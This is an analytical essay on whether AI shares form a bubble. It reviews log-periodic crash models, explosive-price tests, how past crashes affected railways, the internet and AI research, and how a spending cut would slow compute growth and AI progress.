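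### How well the formula fits past crashes

Johansen and colleagues found the predicted pattern before the Wall Street crashes of 1929, 1962 and 1987 and the Hong Kong crash of 1997. In his 2003 review, *Critical Market Crashes*, Sornette concluded that the pattern describes speculative bubbles "with very few exceptions".

Johansen and colleagues also argued that great crashes differ from ordinary falls. Most unbroken declines in the Dow Jones average from 1900 to 1994 follow a simple distribution. Under that distribution, a fall of 23.6 percent or more should happen about once in 18,000 years, but three happened in less than a century. Something must make such falls more common, but it need not be imitation, since one of the three followed the outbreak of the First World War.

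Outside events account for many other crashes. Sornette and colleagues cite a list of 49 unusually large falls in financial markets, of which 25 ended bubbles, 22 followed outside events and 2 were part of a long decline in Japan. They conclude that about two-thirds of crashes come from within the market, but 25 out of 49 is about half. For the major stock indices alone, the share is 19 out of 31, or 61 percent. Some later claims of success don't separate crashes that ended bubbles from those caused by outside events. *Universal Dynamics of Financial Bubbles in Isolated Markets* (2025) counts the 2020 crash among the model's successes, even though it attributes that crash to COVID.

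A good fit after a crash is weak evidence, because a formula with seven parameters can match many shapes. Brée and Joseph (2010) also complain, in *Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law model*, that no test of statistical significance supports the parameter values that count as a warning.

The fit also depends on where the data start. When researchers fitted the basic formula to the S&P 500 index from January 1980 to September 1987, it matched prices until 1985 but not in the two years before the crash. When they used data starting in July 1985, it matched those two years but not the earlier ones.

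Brée and his co-authors call such fits "sloppy" because quite different parameters can match the data about equally well. Sornette and colleagues agree, but say a forecaster can keep many good fits from many starting dates and report the range of critical times. They tested their fitting method on artificial 240-day price series with heavy random noise and a true critical time on day 300. The average estimate was day 296, with a standard deviation of about 20 days.

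That test shows the method can find a critical time when one exists, since the researchers built the pattern into every series. *When Is Log-Periodic Power-Law Analysis Useful for Predicting Network Collapse?* (2026) also examined simulated networks without a built-in pattern. The formula gave accurate early forecasts when the pattern was present. Applied to the raw measurements, it detected none of the 12 collapses that arose without the pattern. The study warns that a high goodness-of-fit score can create false confidence, and recommends checking the data for clear accelerating oscillations.

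More seriously, the explanation behind the formula does not allow a fitted curve to slope downward, since $\mu=\kappa h$ would then imply a negative probability of a crash. Brée and Joseph pointed out that many published fits slope downward for part of the time, and concluded that the hazard mechanism could not have caused most of those bubbles. Sornette and colleagues call the point "well taken and convincing", but suggest that the mechanism still applies to some bubbles, though not all.

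The hazard is never negative if

$$-Bm\ge|C|\sqrt{m^2+\omega^2}$$

Most recent work applies this condition as a filter. But the parameters that Sornette and colleagues chose as typical for their artificial prices ($m=0.7$, $\omega=10$, $B=-0.1$ and $C=0.02$) do not meet it, since the left side is 0.07 and the right side is 0.20. The formula may therefore describe the shape of some bubbles even if rising crash risk does not produce that shape.

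### Forecasts published in advance

Advance forecasts test the theory more fairly than fits to famous crashes. In *The Nasdaq crash of April 2000* (2000), Johansen and Sornette acknowledged two false alarms. After the first, in October 1997, the market fell only 7 percent and quickly recovered. After the second, in October 1999, it also recovered without crashing. They correctly called both cases consistent with the theory, which allows a bubble to end without a crash, but this means that no single false alarm can refute it. Only a long series of forecasts can show whether crashes follow warnings more often than they would by chance.

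Sornette and Johansen retrospectively fitted Hong Kong's Hang Seng index from about 1980 to 1999 in segments of about a year and a half. They counted nine alarms, five to seven of them correct and two to four false. An alarm could count as correct even if the estimated critical time was wrong.

In November 2009 Sornette's group at ETH Zurich began sealing its forecasts. The researchers published a digital fingerprint of each document, a string of characters that would reveal any later change, and released the documents about six months later. This prevented them from hiding failures or adjusting forecasts afterward. Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2009), in *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, reported on the first four:

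- Brazil's stock index and gold both changed course within the forecast windows.
- A European corporate bond index had changed course just before the forecast.
- Cotton showed no clear change.

In the third and much larger round, Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky (2010) named 27 bubbles in *The Financial Bubble Experiment* and gave likely end dates for 25. They later scored their own forecasts from −1 to 1 on a scale they called "somewhat subjective". At least 15 of the 25 end dates got the top score, and at least three got the lowest.

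These results cannot show that the forecasts were better than chance, because the researchers did not report how often other fast-rising assets had corrections at the same time. They had also picked the strongest signals from thousands of price series. At least 20 of the 25 assets had a major correction within three days of 10 November 2010, the last day of data, so most of the forecasts succeeded or failed together. The central windows, which covered the middle 60 percent of the estimated critical times, had opened by 15 November for 18 of the assets.

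*Identifying and Quantifying Financial Bubbles with the Hyped Log-Periodic Power Law Model* (Cao, Shao and colleagues, 2025) combines the formula with the amount and tone of news about a company. Its trading rules earned an average of 34 percent a year in a simulation on US shares from 2018 to 2024. The simulation used past prices, so unlike sealed forecasts, it does not guard against choosing rules to suit the outcome.

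### Tests for explosive prices

Econometricians have developed tests that ask only whether a price is growing explosively, without estimating a critical time. The simplest version compares each value of a series $x$ with the one before:

$$x_t=c+\theta x_{t-1}+e_t$$

Here $c$ is a constant and $e_t$ is a random shock. If $\theta$ is below 1, the effect of a shock fades. If $\theta=1$, the series is a random walk, which is the usual model of a share price without a bubble. If $\theta$ is above 1, departures grow by a constant percentage each period, and the series is explosive. In that case, if $x$ is the logarithm of a price, the price follows a double exponential, which has no singularity.

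The PWY test, which Phillips, Wu and Yu published in 2011, starts from a fixed date and re-estimates $\theta$ with each new observation. The later PSY test, by Phillips, Shi and Yu, also varies the starting date, so it can find several bubbles in one series. Central banks use the PSY test to monitor markets.

Volatility can produce false positives in these tests, because a few large price moves can resemble explosive growth. *Is There an AI Bubble?* (Sarkar and Wells, 2026) develops a version that allows volatility to change over time and uses separate thresholds for the start and end of a bubble. In one set of simulated bubbles, it detected the start in 64 to 98 percent of cases, depending on the timing, compared with 53 to 96 percent for PWY.

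The tests can give different dates even for a famous bubble. Sarkar and Wells date the dot-com bubble in the Nasdaq index from April 1995 to September 2000. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, used the PSY test on monthly data and found explosive growth only in May 1996 and from November 1999 to March 2000.

### AI shares in the 2026 studies

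Neither study found an explosive episode in the Nasdaq index during the AI boom. Sarkar and Wells examined data from 2020 to 2026, and Chen and colleagues examined data up to December 2025. Chen and colleagues note that an earlier study by Basele, Phillips and Shi did find explosive growth in the index, so the result may depend on the data and the form of the test.

Among individual shares, however, Sarkar and Wells found explosive growth between 2022 and 2026 in six of the 12 large technology and chip companies they tested: Alphabet, Nvidia, TSMC, Broadcom, Micron and Palantir. The episodes in Alphabet, TSMC and Micron began in September or October 2025 and were still under way when the data ended. The older PWY test classified 11 of the 12 as explosive, which Sarkar and Wells consider implausible.

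An index can grow steadily while some of its members accelerate. If one-tenth of an index speeds up from 1 to 10 percent growth a month while the rest stays at 1 percent, the whole index speeds up only from 1 to 1.9 percent. Ordinary fluctuations can easily hide that change. The episodes also came at different times, with Nvidia's ending in 2024 and Alphabet's starting in late 2025. TSMC's US shares trade on the New York Stock Exchange, so they are not in the Nasdaq index.

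Sarkar and Wells also picked the largest firms by market value in March 2026, which favors shares that had recently risen a lot. Their threshold gives a false detection for about one random walk in ten, so 12 tests would produce about one false detection on average. When they calculated 95 percent confidence intervals for $\theta$, only Micron's was entirely above 1.

Nvidia shows that an explosive episode can end without a crash. Sarkar and Wells date its "collapse" to September 2024 in their main results and to August 2024 elsewhere in the paper. The test had detected the end of the acceleration, and the share price still reached about $147 that November, up from $18 in January 2023.

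### How rising fundamentals produce false detections

A share price can accelerate because investors expect much higher profits. Chen and colleagues model a new technology that raises dividend growth for some years and then matures. Let $g_t$ be the extra dividend growth in year $t$. The promise of future growth adds

$$V_t=g_{t+1}+\rho g_{t+2}+\rho^2g_{t+3}+\dots$$

to the logarithm of the price, where $\rho$ is a discount factor slightly below 1. As long as the extra growth is still in the future, each year brings it closer, and $V$ grows by a factor of $1/\rho$. In the same equations, a bubble that rational investors are willing to hold is also expected to grow by a factor of $1/\rho$. With their value of 0.97 for the US stock market, both grow by about 3 percent a year. Until the dividends arrive or fail to arrive, prices alone cannot distinguish a justified expectation from a bubble.

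Chen and colleagues simulated prices with such a technology boom and no bubble. The PSY test should have given a false detection in 5 percent of the simulations. It gave one in 93 percent when they applied it to prices with the long-run trend removed, and in 100 percent when they applied it to the ratio of prices to dividends. In the standard test, the only alternative to a bubble is a random walk, so any strong upward bend counts as evidence of a bubble.

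To correct for this, they used data from 2006 to 2019 to estimate how the Nasdaq index moved with investment in information technology, productivity and patents. They then projected the index through 2025 from those three measures and tested the gap between the actual and projected values for explosive growth. They found none, and the index was on average about 17 percent below the projection. When they applied the same method to earlier data, they still found an explosive episode from December 1999 to March 2000, though only at the 10 percent significance level and not with every estimation period they tried.

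For individual companies they used revenue and research spending per share instead. The table compares their results with those of Sarkar and Wells.

| Share or index | Sarkar and Wells, 2022–2026 | Chen and colleagues, standard test | Chen and colleagues, adjusted for fundamentals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | explosive | explosive | no |
| Nvidia | explosive | explosive | no |
| Microsoft | no | explosive | no |
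| Tesla | no | explosive | explosive |
| Apple | no | no | explosive |
| Meta | brief episode only | no | no |
| Amazon | no | no | no |
| Nasdaq index | no in 2020–2026 | no in 2020–2025 | no in 2020–2025 |

The results for Tesla differ partly because both studies found an episode in 2020 and 2021, before the period that the first column covers. For Alphabet and Nvidia, the adjustment explains the disagreement. Sarkar and Wells correct for volatility but not for rising profits. They treat the close match between Nvidia's dates and its earnings announcements as support for their method, but we would also expect such a match if the price was responding to better fundamentals.

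The adjustment can also hide a real bubble. High share prices make it easier for companies to pay for data centers and research, which raises the measures that Chen and colleagues use for fundamentals. The projection would then include part of the bubble. They accept that, because of this limit, a positive result after the adjustment is strong evidence of a bubble, but a negative result shows only that no explosive growth remains beyond what those measures explain.

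Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, review evidence on valuations, revenue and investment and conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". They cite Nvidia's record quarterly revenue of $81.6 billion as evidence of strong fundamentals. They see the most bubble-like pricing in private AI developers, application companies with thin profits and speculative data centers. Tests on large listed companies cannot determine whether these are bubbles, because many of these businesses have no public share price.

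Both statistical studies use data from before the sharp fall in AI shares in autumn 2026. A fall does not by itself prove there was a bubble, since prices also drop when investors have good reason to expect lower profits.

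## What market crashes have done to the technologies behind them

A share price depends on the profits that investors expect, so it can halve in a day if they change their minds. The railway lines and chip factories are still there after a crash, and engineers still know how to build them. A crash can still hurt a technology by cutting off the money for the next line or factory.

A simple equation separates these effects. Let $S$ be the installed stock of some kind of equipment, $I$ the amount that companies add each year and $w$ the fraction that wears out each year:

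$$\frac{dS}{dt}=I-wS$$

The stock of equipment, $S$, grows at the rate $I/S-w$, where $I$ is investment in new equipment and $w$ is the rate at which equipment wears out. If a crash halves $I$, the stock grows more slowly, but it still grows as long as new equipment more than replaces what wears out. A crash therefore threatens a technology's rate of improvement more than its level, and only if the improvement depends on the lost money.

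### British railways after 1845

According to *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012), the best-known index of British railway shares fell 64 percent between mid-1845 and the end of 1849, from 167.9 to 60.5, while the railway network more than doubled.

| Year | Miles in service | Growth on the year before | Annual revenue per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | 2,240 | | £3,280 |
| 1845 | 2,536 | 13% | £3,470 |
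| 1846 | 3,142 | 24% | £3,300 |
| 1847 | 3,945 | 26% | £2,870 |
| 1848 | 5,127 | 30% | £2,560 |
| 1849 | 5,996 | 17% | £2,100 |
| 1850 | 6,621 | 10% | £2,080 |
| 1851 | 6,890 | 4% | £2,220 |

The railway network grew fastest in 1848, three years after the shares peaked. The delay came partly from construction time and partly from the way investors paid. Odlyzko (2012) explains in *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania* that a buyer put down a small deposit, such as £1 on a £20 share, and the company "called" for the rest as building went on. Railway investment peaked in 1847, at about three-quarters the size of the national budget. When shares hit bottom in early 1850, investment was still far higher than in 1845.

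Parliament approved about 8,000 miles of new line during the railway mania, but companies had built only about half of it by the early 1850s.

Odlyzko blames the losses on overbuilding more than on fraud. Promoters had promised lines that would cost about £20,000 a mile and bring in £2,000 a mile each year. The lines usually cost 50 to 100 percent more than that, and most new ones seem to have earned only £1,000 to £1,500 a mile each year. In 1855 the *Economist* praised the railways as engineering but called them "great failures" commercially.

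By 1851 the growth of Britain's railway network had fallen to 4 percent. From then it averaged 1.5 percent a year until the network peaked at about 20,000 miles around 1920. But the crash doesn't explain all of this slowdown. The dominant view in 1845 was that Britain would need 20,000 to 30,000 miles, so investors were roughly right about the ceiling but wrong about how soon it would be profitable to approach it. Investors also came back in the 1860s for a third railway mania, which according to Odlyzko involved about as much real capital investment as the one in the 1840s.

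### Internet traffic and chips after 2000

The dot-com crash was faster and deeper. According to *Introduction for Bubbles and Crashes*, an index of 400 dot-com shares rose tenfold from the end of 1997 to March 2000 and then lost 80 percent in nine months. The broader Nasdaq index fell 78 percent between March 2000 and October 2002 and did not regain its old peak until 2015.

Telecoms companies had borrowed heavily to lay thousands of miles of fiber-optic cable. Many went bankrupt, including Global Crossing, WorldCom and 360networks, as FocusEconomics' *Railway Mania* recounts.

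Internet traffic kept doubling about once a year through the crash, as it had since 1997. Odlyzko estimated that US backbone networks carried 20,000 to 35,000 terabytes in December 2000 and 80,000 to 140,000 in December 2002.

The industry had expected much more. A popular claim was that traffic doubled every hundred days, which would mean more than twelvefold growth a year. Investors were right that growth was exponential but lost their money because they had the wrong doubling time. The cables stayed in the ground, and their new owners could use them without repaying the original cost.

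Chip density also kept rising at its earlier pace, although world chip sales fell by about a third in 2001. Intel moved to a 130-nanometer manufacturing process that year and to a 90-nanometer process in 2003, and each step roughly doubled the number of transistors that fit in a given area. Chipmakers stopped racing to raise clock speeds a few years after the crash because faster chips produced too much heat.

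### AI research after two funding collapses

AI research has had two long slumps in funding, known as AI winters. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill judged most AI work disappointing in a report for Britain's Science Research Council, and British support shrank to a few universities. The US defense research agency, DARPA, cut its AI funding at about the same time. The second slump began in 1987, when ordinary workstations caught up with the specialized computers that AI companies sold. The market for the specialized machines collapsed, and DARPA cut its AI spending again.

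No share index covers AI in either period, but chess ratings are a rare continuous measure of its progress. The table lists approximate ratings for leading programs on the Elo scale, which is logarithmic.

| Year | Program | Approximate rating | Points gained per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | Mac Hack | 1,500 | |
| 1978 | Chess 4.7 | 2,000 | 45 |
| 1983 | Belle | 2,250 | 50 |
| 1988 | Deep Thought | 2,550 | 60 |
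| 1997 | Deep Blue | 2,850 | 33 |

The first AI winter did not visibly slow the rise in computer chess ratings. Progress looks slower after 1988, but the last two ratings are not quite comparable, because Deep Blue's comes from a single six-game match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. IBM paid for Deep Blue, so cuts in government grants are unlikely to have caused any slowdown.

Chess programs improved largely because faster computers let them examine more moves, and businesses kept buying faster computers for reasons unrelated to AI. Other fields of AI relied more on grants and may have lost years of work. Without a comparable measure for those fields, we can conclude from chess only that a funding collapse need not slow every part of a technology.

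### Who pays for the improvement

| Case | Fall in prices or funding | Technology at the time | Who paid for further progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| British railways | Share index down 64%, 1845–1849 | Miles in service up 136%, then a sharp slowdown | Mainly railway shareholders |
| Internet and chips | Nasdaq down 78%, 2000–2002 | Traffic up about fourfold in two years; chip density doubled every two years or so | Internet users and chip buyers throughout the economy |
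| AI research | Government cuts from 1973 and from 1987 | Chess programs gained about 45 points a year | Mostly the wider computer industry |

Growth slowed sharply only for the railways, where every new mile needed money from the kind of investor who had just lost heavily. Internet traffic could grow over cables that companies had already laid, and chess programs ran on computers that other customers had paid to develop.

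Computing power for AI is now more like railway mileage than like computer chess in the 1970s. AI developers and their backers pay for most of the new chips and data centers, and no larger industry would keep buying at the same rate if they stopped.

### Perez's turning point

The economist Carlota Perez regards a crash as a normal stage of every technological revolution. Technology Magazine's *What is Carlota Perez’s deployment framework?* (2026) summarizes the sequence she describes, which lasts 50 to 60 years. In the installation period, speculators pay for new infrastructure and inflate bubbles. A financial crash then forces governments to regulate and to steer capital back toward practical uses. In the deployment period, the technology then spreads through the whole economy until its markets saturate. An August 2025 article about her work, listed under *In the press* on her website,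 is headlined "Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI".

The railway figures give this account some support. Revenue per mile had fallen every year since 1845 but rose in 1851, so people were using the network more intensively just as its expansion slowed. In their review of the AI boom, Wang and Chen give one reason for such delays, which is that companies have to reorganize before a new technology makes them more productive, as they did with electric motors. Investment can therefore come years before the benefits.

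Perez's sequence fits less well over a longer period. British railways had three manias in thirty years. Investors in the first, in the 1830s, eventually earned more than they would have from government bonds. The second ruined many investors, and the third came when, according to Perez, speculation should have given way to steady deployment. Either the 2000 crash or the 2008 crash could be the turning point of the information revolution. AI had winters in the 1970s and 1980s, but it wasn't widely used until decades later.

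Perez also built the theory from a handful of technologies that succeeded, so we can't use it to estimate how often a crash leads to a golden age. Under the theory, an AI crash could come before wider use, but the theory includes no date for one and no estimate of how far computing or capability would fall behind trend.

### Bubbles as a source of funding

Sornette, who helped develop the LPPLS model of bubbles, also thinks bubbles drive innovation. *Nurturing breakthroughs* (Sornette, 2008) argues that societies tend to be cautious, and that herd enthusiasm pushes people to take huge risks that a standard cost-benefit analysis would rule out. Success is rare, but it can lead to extraordinary discoveries.

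Sornette's main example is the Human Genome Project, which had no share price. *Innovation as a social bubble* (Gisler, Sornette and Woodard, 2011) describes how the project's enthusiasts reinforced one another's commitment from the mid-1980s until 2000, well beyond what the known costs and benefits could justify. Noema's *Productive Bubbles* makes a similar case about markets. It calls a bubble productive if the speculation happens to pay for a technology that can transform the economy, as it did with steam railways.

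Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, objects that the obvious lesson of the railway manias is that greedy investors never learn. He quotes Odlyzko, who called the 1860s mania "a disaster for investors" and added that its benefits to society may not have outweighed their losses. A fair test would also compare each bubble with what people would have built without it. Britain might have built its railways more slowly but planned them better, with fewer rival lines between the same towns.

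The genome example also weakens the theory because it relies on a very broad definition of a bubble. If any commitment beyond what a cost-benefit analysis would justify counts as a bubble, almost every ambitious project is one, and a bubble need not end in a crash.

Noema argues that the crash of a bubble does limited damage when speculators have bought shares mostly with their own money, but is devastating when they have borrowed from the core of the banking system, as in 2008. This matters for AI because borrowing now pays for a growing share of the investment.

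### From share prices to computing power

A fall in share prices would affect AI in stages, starting with the cost of raising money. High prices let companies sell new shares on good terms. Ma (2026) reports in *AI boom may be on its last legs amid stock volatility* that in June 2026 alone, Alphabet raised nearly $85 billion by selling shares and SpaceX raised $85.7 billion in its stock market debut. SpaceX and Nvidia also borrowed $25 billion each.

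Companies differ in how much they need this money. The largest cloud companies, or hyperscalers, have profitable older businesses, while smaller "neoclouds" such as CoreWeave borrow heavily to build data centers that they rent out. In an online discussion about the effects of an AI crash, the writer Benjamin Todd argued that shares could crash without a large fall in investment because the hyperscalers' revenue is fairly stable. He admitted that this had become less plausible as debt and spending rose.

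Investors can also reward a company for spending less. On 14 September 2026, Nvidia's shares fell more than 3 percent while those of Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. Roytburg (2026) explains in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* that investors had begun to distinguish companies that need endless AI spending from those that could profit by cutting it. AI spending could therefore fall even if the hyperscalers' shares did not.

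The next delay is between paying for computers and having them running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chips come into use one or two quarters after they are sold. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the lead time at about half a year for buying tens of thousands of chips, one to two years for building a data center, two to three years for a very large one with its own power plant, and four to five years for a new chip factory.

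On these estimates, each tenfold increase in a laboratory's computing power adds about a year to the lead time. At the essay's growth rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar stock of compute around 2030, but the longer lead times would delay this to about 2035, so compute growth would slow even without a crash.

Because of long lead times, past investment also continues to add compute after a crash. Todd thinks a cut in spending might take a couple of years to have an effect, and new advances might have brought investors back by then. The reader he was debating had expected lower investment and slower progress to reinforce each other, but found this less likely after hearing the argument.

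We can estimate the effect of a spending cut with the stock equation. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so two-thirds of it was less than a year old. It also estimates that a dollar buys about 30 percent more computing power each year. The table shows how a stock that has just tripled would grow under different spending paths, leaving out construction delays and worn-out chips.

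| Spending on new compute | Growth of the stock in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises 70% a year | 147% | 132% | 126% |
| Rises 20% a year | 104% | 80% | 69% |
| Stays flat | 87% | 60% | 49% |
| Halves, then stays flat | 43% | 39% | 37% |
| Falls by 80%, then stays flat | 17% | 19% | 21% |

The top row roughly matches recent growth in the hyperscalers' capital spending. Holding spending flat would cut the growth of compute by more than half within two years. Even after an 80 percent cut in spending, the stock of compute would keep growing, though at a small fraction of its old rate.

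Leading laboratories have some protection from a market crash because they can take a larger share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. As that share rises, they have less room to increase it further.

### How much slower compute would slow AI

The most direct estimate of the last step comes from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They assume that a model's time horizon $Y$ depends on training compute $C$ multiplied by the efficiency $A$ of the algorithms. Algorithms improve according to Jones's equation for ideas that get harder to find, with compute for experiments in place of researchers. In the long run, the growth rate of $A$ is then $\lambda/\beta$ times the growth rate of compute. If $Y$ is proportional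 to $(AC)^{\gamma}$, and training and experiments each keep a constant share of the compute, the growth rates $g_Y$ and $g_C$ are related by

$$g_Y=\gamma\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g_C$$

Halving the growth rate of compute would therefore halve the growth rate of time horizons. Better algorithms could not make up the difference, because researchers need compute to find them.

Whitfill and colleagues checked part of this with two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within a family, the algorithms are nearly the same and only the compute varies. On logarithmic axes, time horizon rose with compute in an almost straight line over about four orders of magnitude, with similar slopes in both families. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, though less so after a correction for inefficient training. They acknowledge that two families are thin evidence.

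Under OpenAI's spending plans, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, the equation gives a time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. If the model has to succeed 80 percent of the time instead of half the time, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them takes place after the slowdown.

The proportional rule is more useful than the calendar dates, which rely on the trend up to 2025. In OpenAI's data, compute and time horizons had grown at almost the same rate. If that continued, the growth rates in the spending table would roughly apply to time horizons too. With flat spending, their doubling time would lengthen from about seven or eight months to 21 months by the third year.

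The rule holds only if compute, not research labor, limits progress. It excludes the software feedback loop described earlier, which needs no extra chips. If that loop is strong, a crash would delay AI much less than the rule implies.

### The sell-off of autumn 2026

Five large technology companies working on AI entered the autumn expecting to spend up to $828 billion on infrastructure in 2026, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

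Their future commitments were larger still. *3万亿美元AI豪赌* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), cites a Bloomberg count of more than $3 trillion for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle combined. About $1.3 trillion is for leases and $1.9 trillion for other purchases. Alphabet's share is over $1 trillion, nearly eight times the figure a year earlier. Some of Meta's leases run for 30 years, and part of the total is unrelated to data centers.

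Some of these businesses invest more cash than their operations generate. Alphabet and Meta both have negative free cash flow, and Oracle expects its own to stay negative until 2028. Oracle also relies partly on supplier financing and customer prepayments.

The Nasdaq index reached a record on 6 October. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) describes the worst of the decline that followed. On 5 November, two days after US midterm elections in which voters backed limits on data centers, chip shares fell by as much as 11 percent. The neoclouds CoreWeave and Nebius had lost at least half their value in a month, and the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record. Amazon and Alphabet fell only 2 to 3 percent. Stanciuc's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq closed about 12 percent below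 its record.

A month later, on 4 December, the index closed slightly lower at 24,187. Nvidia lost almost 8 percent that day and Oracle hit its lowest price in more than three years, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). The fall is severe for the most indebted companies, but the index as a whole has fallen far less than the 78 percent it lost after March 2000. In June, the forecasting firm Capital Economics had expected the S&P 500 to end 2026 at 8,250 before falling 21 percent in 2027. On 4 December it was at 7,297, so the rally the firm expected before the fall had not happened.

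Part of the decline came from investors selling because they expected fewer data centers. A constraint on the technology therefore lowered share prices, the reverse of the usual account of a crash. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put around 30 percent of the US data-center capacity expected in 2028 at risk. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) quotes analyst Dan Ives's forecast that at least 10 percent of the 800 to 1,000 planned US sites will disappear.

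Ives still expected the industry's capital spending to exceed $1 trillion "easily" in 2027. He now expected its growth rate to peak in 2027 rather than in 2028 or 2029, so he was forecasting slower growth, not a fall in spending. Spending of $1 trillion would be about 20 percent above the 2026 figure, which corresponds to the second row of the spending table.

### Storm's case that the investment must fail

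In *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on 'Scaling' AI*, the economist Storm (2025) argues that the investment in scaling AI will fail for four reasons. Revenue will not cover the cost. Companies will have to borrow huge sums to buy chips that become obsolete in two or three years. Shortages of workers, materials and grid connections will increase the time it takes to build a large data center from about two years to seven or more. Language models will remain untrustworthy however much computing power developers add.

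Storm's most testable claim is about OpenAI's revenue. He cites a calculation that it would have to grow from $13 billion in 2025 to $983 billion in 2030 to support the $1.4 trillion of infrastructure the company had planned. At a steady pace, revenue would have to multiply by 2.4 every year, reaching an annualized $43 billion or so by the end of November 2026. Storm called this path insane, but OpenAI was slightly ahead of it, since Xinhua puts the actual figure at about $50 billion.

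Staying on this path requires revenue to grow about 15 percent every two months, but OpenAI's had been roughly flat for two months and was nearly 20 percent below the company's target for the quarter. From $50 billion, revenue would still have to more than double every year until 2030.

Anthropic's annualized revenue grew even faster in early 2026, according to Epoch AI. It rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter and was approaching $45 billion by May, a pace Epoch AI considers almost certainly unsustainable. Storm cites a JPMorgan estimate that the AI industry needs $650 billion a year in revenue indefinitely to earn a 10 percent return on its investment through 2030. Anthropic's and OpenAI's latest figures total about $95 billion, about a seventh of that, though other companies also earn money from AI.

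Storm underestimated demand partly because of an arithmetic error. He writes that 5 percent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users pay for it, and gives this as about 4 million people instead of 40 million. He also predicts both an oversupply of AI services and data centers that nobody can build in time. These predictions conflict, because slow construction would keep computing power scarce. In the first months of 2026, the price of renting AI chips rose by about 30 percent.

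Revenue growth doesn't refute his point about costs. He cites an estimate that OpenAI spent $12.4 billion over seven quarters just to run its models on Microsoft's computers, while its revenue was at least $6.8 billion. A company in that position can lose more money even as its sales double.

Storm's argument about obsolete chips also weakens the comparison with railways and fiber. Track laid in the 1840s could carry trains for decades, and fiber laid by companies that went bankrupt could carry traffic for many years. Buildings and power connections would also last after an AI crash. But owners would keep running the chips only while their output was worth more than the electricity they used, so a long halt in investment would eventually shrink the stock of working AI compute.

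## How a technology nears a ceiling and another takes over

A technology can slow down even while investors are willing to pay for more of it, because further gains get harder as it nears a ceiling. The usual model of this slowdown is the logistic equation:

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=rA\left(1-\frac{A}{K}\right)$$

Here $A$ is the level of the technology, $K$ is the ceiling and $r$ is the growth rate without a ceiling. While $A$ is small compared with $K$, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. As $A$ approaches $K$, the bracket shrinks toward zero and so does growth.

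The logistic equation is easiest to solve for the ratio of the growth achieved to the growth remaining, $u=A/(K-A)$. Differentiating $u$ and substituting the equation gives $du/dt=ru$, so this ratio grows exponentially throughout. Solving $u=u_0e^{rt}$ for $A$ gives the S-curve formula used earlier, $A=K/(1+(K/A_0-1)e^{-rt})$.

We can also use the ratio $u$ to calculate how long the slowdown takes. As a technology goes from 10 to 90 percent of its ceiling, $u$ rises from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81, which takes $\ln81/r$, or about $4.4/r$. For a technology that starts out growing at 10 percent a year, this is about 44 years.

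### What sets the ceiling

Physics, cost and demand can each set a ceiling. In a transistor, a thin insulating layer separates the control electrode, or gate, from the silicon below. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) reports that significant current leaks through this layer once it is less than seven atoms thick. This leakage sets a physical limit on how thin a layer of a given material can usefully be.

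Cost often sets a lower ceiling than physics does. According to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), air can cool a processor that uses up to about 130 watts, but only with a massive heat sink and a fan. Liquid cooling can remove more heat, but most buyers of personal computers would not pay for it.

Demand for further improvement can run out before a technology reaches its ceiling or another takes over. The forecaster Theodore Modis points out in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that people no longer ask for faster cars or thinner pocket calculators. He expects the same of computing. Kurzweil forecast machines that do $10^{50}$ calculations a second or more, and Modis thinks computers will fall short of that by a factor of at least $10^{25}$, mostly because nobody will want that much computing power.

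Ceilings set by cost and demand can rise as people get richer, prices fall and new uses appear. AI, for example, has added to demand for computing power since Modis wrote in 2012.

### Modis's forecasts

Modis argues that the ceiling of any important exponential trend must be fairly close. He starts by comparing an S-curve with the exponential that matches its early growth. When the S-curve has reached a fraction $p$ of its ceiling, the exponential is higher by $p/(1-p)$ of the S-curve's level. The gap is 11 percent when the S-curve is at 10 percent of its ceiling, 15 percent when it is at 13 percent, and 100 percent when it is at 50 percent. Modis considers a 15 percent gap too large to miss, so a trend that still looks exponential should grow at least sevenfold before it reaches its ceiling.

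To set an upper limit on further growth, he assumes that a growth process cannot seriously affect society until it reaches roughly a tenth of its ceiling, just as a seedling below a tenth of a tree's height is still vulnerable to rabbits. In his three examples (US oil production, transistors per chip and world population), the trend became important at 7 to 13 percent of the ceiling. From there it could grow at most 14-fold, which he considers too little for a singularity.

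The calculation of the gap is correct, but the logistic equation doesn't relate a technology's importance to its distance from the ceiling. A leading microprocessor had about 1.2 million transistors in 1989, when computers had already changed most offices, and that count has since risen more than 50,000-fold.

The table compares Modis's forecasts with what happened.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
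|---|---|---|
| AIDS deaths in the US | Level off at 2.3% of all deaths in the 1990s | Leveled off by about 1995, then fell |
| Transistors per microprocessor | Less than an eightfold further increase | About 30-fold between 2012 and 2023 |
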